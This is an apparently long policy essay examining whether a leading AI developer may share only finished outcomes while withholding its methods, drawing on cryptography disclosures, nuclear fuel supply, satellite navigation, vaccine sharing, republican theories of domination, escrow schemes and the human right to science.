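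On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but this time outside cryptographers had no account of them to read. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

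Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use, but wouldn't name them. Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers in their joint statement on 5 December.

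The public could not verify whether the weaknesses exist, how serious they are, or whether the new standards avoid them. It had only the word of two companies and two governments. These four sources were not all independent, because the companies had told the American government, and the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's use of "valid" suggests that somebody had checked the mathematics, but Martin doesn't report who did so or how. Two competitors finding weaknesses separately is more persuasive, but the public has only the companies' word for that too.

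The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Both had planned to switch their own systems to new encryption several years from now, but they now promise to do it in the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check part of this promise, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it uses. A company is unlikely to do so much extra work for a threat it doesn't believe in, but both also benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

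The joint statement narrowed the list of possible targets, and the officials' remarks added clues. Whitehouse said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that an attack needs rare skills or a lot of computing power. The companies' deadline gives some idea of how long they think they have. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on websites. A rival would probably look at these early, though they may have nothing to do with the discovery, since the guidance covers methods that were already unapproved for government use.

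Secrecy also caused problems for people who weren't trying to break anything. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and an American official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts.

A zero-knowledge proof would have solved only part of this problem. It hides why a statement is true but not the statement itself, so the companies would have had to name the weak algorithm, or at least publish a list that included it. Google could use such a proof because it was willing to say which curve it had attacked.

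### Which outcomes can be shared this way

People could act sensibly on the December warning without being able to check it, because they could judge the remedy. The new standards are public, and cryptographers have spent years trying to break them. The NCSC already wanted the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030 and didn't change that date after the discovery. Someone who disbelieved the announcement but followed the advice would only be doing planned work early. Following the advice would have required far more trust if the companies had told everyone to install a secret replacement of their own design.

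The same reasoning applies to other outcomes. Recipients can accept an outcome without knowing the method if they can measure what matters to them and if any failure would show up before it did much damage.

| Outcome | What the recipient can check | Main remaining risk | Acceptable without the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to a puzzle, such as the factors of a number | Everything, before use | Hardly any | Yes |
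| Treated water | Known pollutants, every day | A pollutant nobody tests for | Yes, while testing continues |
| New drug | Its ingredients, and its effects in trials | Rare or delayed harm | Often, if its use expands slowly |
| Program that controls treatment plants | Its behaviour in tests | Simultaneous failure of every plant | Only with inspection or independent limits |
| Advice whose results appear in 30 years | Hardly anything | Never learning that it was wrong | Rarely |

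Expanding a drug's use slowly is safer because each stage tests it again. If 3,000 patients come to no harm, then 30,000, then 300,000, the upper limit on the rate of harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Catching slow harms requires a delay of several years between stages. For the control program, the town could install a simple valve from another manufacturer that limits the dose of each chemical regardless of the program's commands. The valve would prevent an overdose but not a shutdown, so the town would also need a way to run the plant by hand.

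The acceptable risk also depends on what would happen without the outcome. A patient who will otherwise die within a year may reasonably take a drug that has been through one small trial. A vaccine for healthy children needs much stronger evidence, because most of them would stay well without it.

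## Dependence on the supplier

A town can test its water every day and know that the leader's filters work, but the tests won't help if the leader stops sending filters. A recipient depends on a supplier to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. The benefit matters to the recipient.
2. The recipient has no good substitute.
3. The supplier can stop the benefit at will.

The first obstetric forceps met all three conditions. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed the instrument in the early 1600s and kept it secret for more than three generations. They hid it in their bags and used it under surgical drapes, so a mother could benefit from it without learning how it worked. In a difficult birth her other options were often fatal, and the family decided whom to attend. The monopoly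 ended only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published the details of a similar device, which he had invented independently, in 1723.

How much the town depends on the leader varies with the form of help it has been getting:

| What the leader supplied | What the town has after supply stops |
|---|---|
| An explanation | The knowledge, which it can go on using |
| A delivered program | The program, until it needs a repair |
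| A hosted program | Nothing |
| Filters | Clean water until the last filter wears out |
| A treatment service | Nothing |

An explanation reveals the most about the leader's methods and leaves the town the least dependent. A service that nobody watches reveals very little, but the town needs it again the next day. A leader that picks the form of help that best protects its methods will therefore often make recipients more dependent. One-off benefits are an exception. For example, the leader can't take back a cure, so a cured patient no longer depends on the leader.

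### Power that the supplier never uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to explain why people might object to a supplier's power even if the supplier never uses it. He draws on a republican idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. In his example, a worker can say what she likes about the government at election time only because her employer, who could fire her for it, is willing to let her.

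The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two standard examples. A slave whose master leaves him alone is better off than one whose master whips him, but he is no less a slave. A colony that its rulers mostly ignore may have fewer laws than it would after independence, yet most people would say independence would make it freer. In a conversation published by Persuasion, Pettit mentions that the American colonists of the 1760s still had a grievance after the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, because Parliament declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished.

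Suppose the leader's government proposes a trade rule that would harm the town's country. Nobody mentions water, but the country's trade minister votes for the rule, knowing that 300 towns rely on the leader's filters. The leader has delivered on time and made no threats. The relationship still fails Pettit's test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, because the minister has good reason to defer.

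Withdrawing a benefit is less obviously interference, because a leader that had never offered the town a filter would have taken nothing away from it. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) quotes an early definition of Pettit's, under which interference means intentionally worsening someone's choice situation relative to a baseline that depends on context. If the town closed its old treatment plant because the filters were reliable, losing them would leave it worse off than if the leader had never come. The town's complaint therefore grows stronger the longer it relies on the filters.

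Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit presents Kolodny's view, subordination can exist only between individual people who deal with each other, so neither a company nor a state could subordinate a town. If Kolodny is right, the town has to base its complaint on something else, such as the risk of losing its water. That risk is enough to explain most of what governments have done to avoid dependence.

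### Why most suppliers don't dominate their customers

Almost everybody depends on suppliers for food, electricity and medicine, and few people feel that their baker dominates them. If Pettit's account implied that such suppliers dominate their customers, it would count too many relationships as domination.

Taylor answers that competition protects customers much as the rule of law protects citizens. He cites Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers isn't absolutely dependent on any one of them. A shopper with several bakers to choose from is equally safe. Taylor's example of weak competition is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda mining company was nearly the only employer. Workers with nowhere else to go are at the mercy of their managers.

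Law can also limit a supplier's power where competition is impossible. An electricity company may have no competitors, but many countries restrict when it can cut off a household, and a court or regulator enforces the restrictions. Some republican theorists consider power acceptable only if it follows reliable rules that everyone knows, and others only if the people affected control it. An electricity company's power can meet either standard.

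If a leader has a long lead, recipients might be unable to switch suppliers or hold it accountable. A customer disappointed with a leader three months ahead can switch to a slightly older model from another supplier. But if the leader is five years ahead in curing a disease, patients have no alternative, and foreign patients can't vote in the leader's country or easily use its courts. The lead that the leader wants to preserve therefore also gives it power over recipients.

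Having alternative suppliers may not protect a country either. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that workers can have reasonable options and still suffer structural domination. A country that can choose between three AI companies could be in a similar position if one government can stop all three from serving it.

### Nuclear fuel in place of enrichment

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, and the machines that enrich it for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. In the 2000s, governments and companies that already supplied fuel proposed guaranteeing it to other countries, partly to give them less reason to build enrichment plants. These proposals resemble an outcomes-only model, since customers would get fuel but not the technology to enrich it.

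*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that almost all proposals for multilateral fuel arrangements came from existing or potential suppliers. Many potential customers were indifferent or feared a suppliers' cartel. Buyelwa Sonjica, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, warned that such schemes could make existing inequalities worse. The study faulted the suppliers for not consulting their customers. The Arms Control Association's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* reports that several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, strongly opposed plans for a fuel reserve, even though no country would have given up its right to enrich uranium. As with peaceful nuclear explosions, many countries wanted to keep the option of doing the work themselves.

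Iran often cites its own experience with Eurodif, a consortium of five countries. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that in 1974 the shah lent France $1 billion for Eurodif's uranium enrichment plant. In return, Iran could buy 10 per cent of the output. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled the deal because it wasn't interested in nuclear power. The two countries argued over money until 1991. By then Iran wanted the fuel again, but France said the contract had expired and refused to deliver any.

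Iranian officials blame American pressure for the loss and call their own enrichment a necessary backup to fuel from Russia, according to the Washington Institute. A government that wanted the option of a bomb might give the same explanation. Iran had also obtained centrifuge designs in 1987, four years before the settlement, so France's later refusal can't have started the programme. But the collapse of a later supply deal did contribute to Iran making its own fuel for a reactor that produced medical isotopes. The Stimson Center's *Broken past broken promises make no uranium enrichment a deal breaker* describes the 2009 proposal, under which foreign powers would have enriched Iran's uranium further for the reactor. The deal collapsed because of infighting in Iran and pressure for sanctions in the West.

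Most countries with nuclear power accept dependence on foreign enrichment. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and later signed fuel contracts with several companies from different countries. Giving up enrichment carried little risk because uranium fuel has a working international market, which the leading AI's work would not have.

### Satellite navigation

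The United States lets everyone use the civilian signals of its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. Until May 2000, however, its military deliberately degraded them, which could cause position errors of up to 100 metres.

The European Union approved the development of its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 and began offering services in 2016. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that without it Europe would become a vassal of the United States. China started work on BeiDou in 1994 and completed its global network in 2020. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that the army had lost track of missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1996 because the Americans had interfered with GPS, but nobody has confirmed this.

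Europe and China each spent billions on their own satellite navigation systems, although the United States had never switched off civilian GPS worldwide. Besides fearing dependence, Europe wanted work for its space industry and China wanted accurate weapons. But both would have had much less reason to pay for their own systems if they had trusted GPS completely. The United States lost the ability to decide who could navigate by satellite, but no secret, because the principles behind the technology were already public.

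### Vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries depended on others for vaccine doses and know-how. By late October 2021, high-income countries had administered 133 doses for every 100 people and low-income countries 4, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025). Large drug companies mostly refused to share their manufacturing know-how, so South Africa's Afrigen had to copy Moderna's vaccine without the company's help.

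COVAX, an international programme set up in 2020 to share vaccines more fairly, was meant to prevent this. But nearly three quarters of its first supplies came from a single Indian manufacturer. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* describes how India banned vaccine exports during its own severe wave in March 2021, which left COVAX 90 million doses short. COVAX had aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of that year, but it supplied its billionth only in January 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*. India was trying to protect its own population, which shows that recipients can lose a benefit even when nobody means to control them.

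Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after long arguments about sharing know-how. Developing countries wanted a way to compel companies to share the trade secrets needed for manufacturing, but the agreement promotes technology transfer only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Medicines Law & Policy sees some value even in this wording, because it doesn't affect countries' existing legal rights to compel access.

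The agreement isn't yet in force. The WHO explains that countries can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported on 2 November that negotiators had failed to agree on the annex since July 2025. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said nobody wanted their response to the next pandemic to "depend on charity". WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

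### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time (EIN Presswire, 2026, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*), so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

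Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis in late June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the standoff ended in a "fragile truce".

Anthropic wanted to sell to these customers, as the Indian vaccine manufacturer presumably did, but each supplier's government stopped it. A recipient therefore has to consider both whether the supplier is trustworthy and who else can stop the supply. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This would make the government's power less arbitrary, in the republican sense, for Americans, who could challenge it and vote, but it would do less for foreigners.

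The order cut off access to a model but did not affect results that customers already had. A program written with Fable 5 in early June still worked two weeks later. Finished outcomes are safer than access in this respect, as long as the recipient doesn't need a steady supply of new ones.

Customers also had alternatives. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that use of Chinese open models had surged in recent weeks, but attributed this to users trying to cut costs, so it is weak evidence that the order drove customers away. Axios also reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. A foreign customer who bought from both companies as a precaution would still have depended on suppliers subject to the same government.

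### How fear of dependence shortens the lead

A state that withholds AI knowledge to protect its lead may give other states a reason to develop that knowledge themselves. Suppose the leading state's drugs, filters and repairs are worth $20 billion a year to another country. If the supply stopped, that country would need five years to replace them and would lose $100 billion in the meantime. It could protect itself against that loss by building its own AI programme for $30 billion.

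If the country puts the chance of a cutoff at 10 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the programme isn't worth the money. Then the leader cuts off another country in a dispute. The first country raises its estimate to 40 per cent, which brings the expected loss to $40 billion, and it starts building. By cutting off one recipient, the leader has given every other recipient a reason to become a rival.

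In this example, a stockpile could also break the cycle. If the country held three years' supply in its own warehouses, it would lose two years of benefits in a cutoff, or $40 billion. Even at a 40 per cent chance of a cutoff, the expected loss would be only $16 billion, so the country would not build. The leader could also make a cutoff less likely, for instance by binding itself to continue supplying the country.

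The real cases fit this reasoning loosely. Europe and China built navigation systems, and Iran built enrichment plants, but all three also had other motives. Most states could not build a leading AI at any price, so the feedback mainly concerns a few large states, which are also the rivals that matter most to the leader.

### Lost skills and lost bargaining power

In the example, the country always needs five years to replace the leader's help. In practice this time would probably grow, because the country's own engineers and chemists would retire and nobody would train successors for work that the leader does better. If it grew to eight years, the loss from a cutoff would rise from $100 billion to $160 billion.

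Skills may fade quickly even among people who are still working. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. These doctors were still doing the examinations themselves. Under an outcomes-only model they might not do them at all, and they would become worse at judging whether the leader had done them well.

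*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a broader loss of influence. It argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can make demands by refusing to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, refusing would have little effect. People's formal rights might survive for a while, but institutions would have less reason to respect them. This can happen without any AI rebelling, since each decision to replace people with AI can make sense to whoever makes it. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law.

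Countries could lose bargaining power in the same way. In the WHO talks, vaccine makers want samples and genetic data from new pathogens, which poorer countries have. The Africa Group proposes that manufacturers get these only after signing a contract to share the benefits. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that companies could get the genetic sequences anyway, but argued that this is no substitute for lawful, traceable access. If they can, the countries have less to bargain with than they think. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India's huge market as a possible source of leverage over AI companies. That leverage would last only as long as the companies needed Indian customers.

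One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people don't have to be useful to keep power, provided that AI systems faithfully do what their users want. A pensioner does no paid work but still has a vote, savings and a lawyer. Someone with a faithful AI assistant could ask it to watch the government, explain a proposed law, or warn her that she was giving up too much. If everybody had an equally capable assistant to represent them, people could notice that they were losing power and stop it.

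This objection is fairly persuasive where capable AI is widely available, though it assumes that people would act on the warnings in time. It is much weaker under an outcomes-only arrangement, because the leader keeps the best AI for itself. A country negotiating with the leader over its water supply would have to rely on older AI than the leader uses.

### What could make dependence safer

**Stockpiles** reveal almost nothing more than a single unit would, since a rival needs only one filter to copy the design. If the recipient keeps the stock on its own territory, nobody has to enforce its access. Small countries may prefer to share a reserve, but then somebody must decide who can use it. The IAEA opened a shared reserve in Kazakhstan in 2019, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one large reactor. NTI, an American organisation that works against nuclear threats, noted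 in its account of the plans for such reserves that a state would not qualify while the IAEA's board was considering doubts about its compliance with inspections. A country in a political dispute might therefore lose its backup along with its normal supply. Stockpiles also can't hold services, or a vaccine against a virus that hasn't appeared yet.

**Having several suppliers** protects a recipient without anyone having to enforce a promise. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, phones that also used GPS could still find their location. If a second supplier already exists, buying from it doesn't reveal the leader's methods. But if the leader has to create one by licensing its methods to another company, that company learns much of what the leader wanted to protect. The suppliers also need to be in different countries, as the events of June 2026 showed.

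**Binding supply contracts** need not leak knowledge, but they are hard to enforce against a government. A court might award a foreign customer compensation, but it is unlikely to make a state lift an export ban it considers vital to its security. The Africa Group's proposal is stronger because a company that broke its contract would risk losing access to the next pathogen. A supplier can also give up the means of breaking its promise. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal as the older ones had. An AI leader could do something similar by delivering programs that run without contacting its computers, though buyers could then study them.

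**Shared ownership** helps only if the owners get some control. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Iran still owned 40 per cent of a company that held a quarter of the Eurodif consortium, giving it an effective stake of 10 per cent. Under the 1991 settlement, the stake gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to any enriched uranium. French law alone governed the plant, and the Arms Control Association says the foreign partners knew too little about the technology to judge decisions such as new investments. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, operates under a treaty that gives the three governments a more equal position. But its technology leaked in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

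Germany proposed a compromise in 2007. An international company would run an enrichment plant on land under the IAEA's administration, and the agency would decide who received the fuel. The machines would be a "black box" that only their supplier could enter. The AI equivalent would be a data centre on neutral ground, where an international body decided who received the AI's help and only the leader's staff could reach the model. UNIDIR expected that finding a host for the plant would be difficult, and nobody has built it. The arrangement would also let the supplier withdraw its technicians.

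**Escrow** means depositing the knowledge with a third party, which releases it if supply stops. Software companies already do this with source code, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. The knowledge stays secret before release unless somebody steals the deposit, which would be an obvious target. The leader can reduce that risk by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

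Suppose the key is 7. The leader draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which passes through 7 where *x* = 0, and gives each of three custodians one other point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One custodian learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic. The leader can require three custodians out of five by using a curve instead of a line. Three dishonest custodians could then release the key too early, and three who obeyed the leader's government could block its release, so the custodians should be in countries that don't take orders from each other.

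They would also have to decide whether supply had really stopped, and why. A rival that wanted the knowledge might provoke a cutoff by refusing to pay. And a written deposit lacks the know-how that Afrigen had to develop for itself. An independent team would need to make a filter from the documents periodically to check that they were complete, and its members would learn the method.

Escrow works best for individual techniques. Releasing the recipe for a filter would let towns make their own. The leader would lose its filter business, but the recipe would hardly help a rival build the leading AI. If the benefit is work that only the leading AI can do, such as repairing a network after an unfamiliar attack, the deposit would have to contain the AI itself, and no leader that wanted to protect its lead would agree to that.

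## Who may decide to withhold the knowledge?

Escrow, stockpiles and second suppliers make it safer to depend on the leader, but the leader still decides what to keep secret. Withholding knowledge may have good effects even if the leader has no right to make that decision for everyone. A woman who catches a burglar and locks him in her cellar for a year may prevent as many burglaries as a court that sends him to prison, but she has no right to do it. Conversely, a parliament may make a bad decision that it had the right to make.

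Suppose the leader's AI develops a cure for a common cancer. The cure is an engineered virus that can't reproduce and carries a drug into the tumour inside a shell the immune system doesn't recognise. The leader sells the cure but keeps the AI's method for designing such shells secret. A laboratory that reads the virus's genes from a used vial learns about only this one shell. The method is far more valuable, because researchers could use it to treat dozens of other diseases, but it is also more dangerous, because someone could use it to help a deadly virus get past existing vaccines.

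### The case for withholding

The case has four premises:

1. Some knowledge would let a small group cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can take knowledge back once it is public.
3. A leader that keeps its lead can use the time to make its AI safe.
4. People still get the benefits, as finished outcomes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) discusses versions of most of these. For the first, he imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to defend against. The more independent groups have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, by accident or on purpose.

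The shell method may be knowledge of this kind, but most knowledge withheld under an outcomes-only model isn't. The kiln temperature for a ceramic filter is worth money to a competitor, but nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe. Defenders can also use dangerous knowledge. Vaccine makers, for example, could use the shell method to prepare for the viruses it makes possible.

The second premise is true of almost any knowledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Amodei applies it to open-weight models, whose developers can't update the safeguards after release. But the premise is a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy, as an invented example shows. Publishing the shell method would lead to other cures that save 10,000 lives, but there is a 1 per cent chance it would also enable an epidemic that kills 2 million people. A year of study would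 reveal whether the method is that dangerous, and the delay would mean saving 9,000 lives instead of 10,000.

| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Publish now | −10,000 |
| Study for a year, then publish if it is safe | about 8,900 |
| Never publish | 0 |

Waiting is best only if somebody does the study, the leader then acts on it, and nobody else publishes first. If ten laboratories have the method and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a good reason for laboratories to consult each other before publishing, but it also means one leader's silence achieves little once several rivals know the same thing.

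To support the third premise, Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working, or one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with close rivals might lose the race if it used either mechanism. Openness brings those rivals closer because developers with the same algorithms are separated only by computing power and data.

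A company with a lead has room to be cautious, but it may use the lead for something else. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. Amodei writes in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does this but says that it sometimes doesn't. He also argues that a company that races ahead to set a good example leads others to race.

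The leader may also lose its lead to theft. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal the strongest AI, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

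Secrecy can also make an AI less safe. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what their AI can do. Outsiders could correct that bias if they could examine the system.

The fourth premise holds for patients who want to be well, but not for researchers who want to understand the cure. It also depends on the leader continuing to deliver the outcomes. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race, which supports sharing outcomes generously. But he also points out that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share if the developer can reverse it, and a promise to share finished outcomes has the same weakness.

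### Which knowledge Bostrom would share

Bostrom treats openness as several separate choices, and his view differs from one to the next:

| What a developer could disclose | Bostrom's view | Under a strict outcomes-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and safety techniques | Clearly good, unless it reveals too much else | Techniques stay secret |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust | The leader can disclose them |
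| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may race harder | The outcomes reveal some of this |
| Science and source code | Useful early on, risky as very advanced AI approaches | Stay secret |

Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's worries about racing would still have reason to reject strict outcomes-only sharing, since it hides safety techniques that other developers could use. Bostrom calls his analysis preliminary and says the answer depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year, so anyone who gives priority to people alive now has a strong reason to want the benefits soon, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

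### Whether the leader may decide alone

Even if withholding the shell method would have the best effects, the leader needs some claim to the right to make that decision. It could argue that it made the discovery with its own money and that the law lets companies keep trade secrets. That argument is good for the filter but less convincing for the shell method, because a company that says it is protecting the public is claiming to judge what is good for everyone, which goes beyond managing its own property.

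The leader could also argue that whoever makes a dangerous discovery must either publish it or withhold it, and that publishing also decides for everyone and can't be undone. This is a strong argument for withholding the discovery at first, but it weakens with each month in which the leader could have consulted someone else.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. The shell method raises the same difficulty. Secrecy protects the public from a new virus and the company from competing cancer treatments, so outsiders can't tell which of these was the company's reason for withholding the knowledge.

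The record of past warnings doesn't settle it either. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that Anthropic presented Mythos as too dangerous to release, then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it to anyone who would pay. He compares this with OpenAI's 2019 warnings about its model GPT-2. But a company that honestly withheld a model until its safeguards were ready would behave the same way. Somebody outside the company would have to see its reasons to tell the difference.

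### The right to take part in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a binding treaty, mentions only a right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". On its own, the Covenant's wording seems to allow sharing only outcomes, since a cured patient enjoys a benefit of science.

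The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, rejects that reading in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The comment defines the benefits of science as material results such as vaccines, scientific knowledge itself, and the role of science in forming critical citizens. It denies that the right divides people into scientists and a general public "entitled only to enjoy the benefits" of their research. Everyone also has a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction.

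The committee bases this partly on the Covenant's drafting history, which shows that the drafters meant Article 15 to develop Article 27. It also notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration use verbs meaning "participate" where the English text uses "share". It adds that advising poor countries to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between states. A country that received cures but no methods would be even worse off, because it couldn't do applied science either.

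A state may restrict the right only if the restriction has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare in a democratic society and is compatible with the nature of the right. The restriction must also be proportionate, so if several measures would achieve the aim, the state has to choose the least restrictive. Under this test, a government could perhaps keep the shell design method secret, but it could not use the same danger to justify hiding the trial results or how to store the vials, because publishing those would not help anyone make a weapon.

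The committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which people should act to avoid unacceptable harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Unacceptable harm includes harm that is serious and effectively irreversible, which would include a new epidemic. But in controversial cases the committee wants the risks made public so that society can decide whether to accept them. The details of a dangerous method could therefore be kept secret, as long as the public is told that the method exists.

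The right has less force against the leader than this may suggest. Global Campus of Human Rights describes the committee's comment as authoritative guidance, but *Innovating in uncharted terrain* stresses that it isn't binding. Its influence therefore depends on whether people regard it as legitimate. The Covenant itself binds states but not companies, and the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

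States that have ratified the treaty must stop private bodies from interfering with the right, such as by blocking access to knowledge. But the committee accepts private research and intellectual property as incentives, while warning that they can put essential medicines out of reach. Its comment does not clearly oblige a company to publish a trade secret. Patents fit the right better than trade secrets because patents require publication.

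### Good results and public decisions

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives a different reason why good results may not be enough. His subject is public decisions that people have to obey, such as laws, court judgments and tax audits. He argues in three steps:

1. A legitimate procedure for making such decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
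2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Suppose a government asks the leader's AI which districts to quarantine during an epidemic. The AI chooses well and the epidemic ends sooner, but the government can tell residents only that the system picks the districts where infection would spread fastest. Danaher considers such a general description insufficient, because respecting people as equals requires letting them examine and dispute the factors behind the decision. They don't need to follow every detail of the program.

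He names trade secrecy as one of three obstacles to understanding. The others are that programmers often can't interpret what a machine-learning system has learned, and that each new algorithm depends on many older ones. Publication would remove only the secrecy. If nobody can follow the AI's reasons for the quarantine, the leader doesn't help the residents by publishing its code.

Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle such systems. He concedes that they can catch more tax evaders than understaffed agencies do, and that careful design might make them less biased than officials. He favours judging a procedure by both its results and its fairness, so a large enough gain in lives saved could outweigh some loss of understanding. Volkov (2025) goes further in his reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations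 of people's rights that follow from it. On that view, residents would have a complaint if secrecy kept them from challenging a wrongful quarantine, but not merely because they couldn't follow the calculation.

Danaher's argument applies if a state makes it a crime to publish the shell method, because the state would then be coercing scientists and would owe them reasons they could examine. It could give reasons for the ban without revealing the method. The argument doesn't cover a patient who chooses the cancer cure, since nobody is forcing her.

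### The companies on concentrated power

Altman was repeating one of OpenAI's founding arguments when he said in July 2026 that he wanted to put AI in everyone's hands. Bostrom quotes Musk as saying in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Musk said this only weeks before Sutskever's email about sharing the fruits of AI but not the science.

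In the same month as Altman's remarks, OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. According to Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that greater scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI replied that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but it hadn't explained how that would work.

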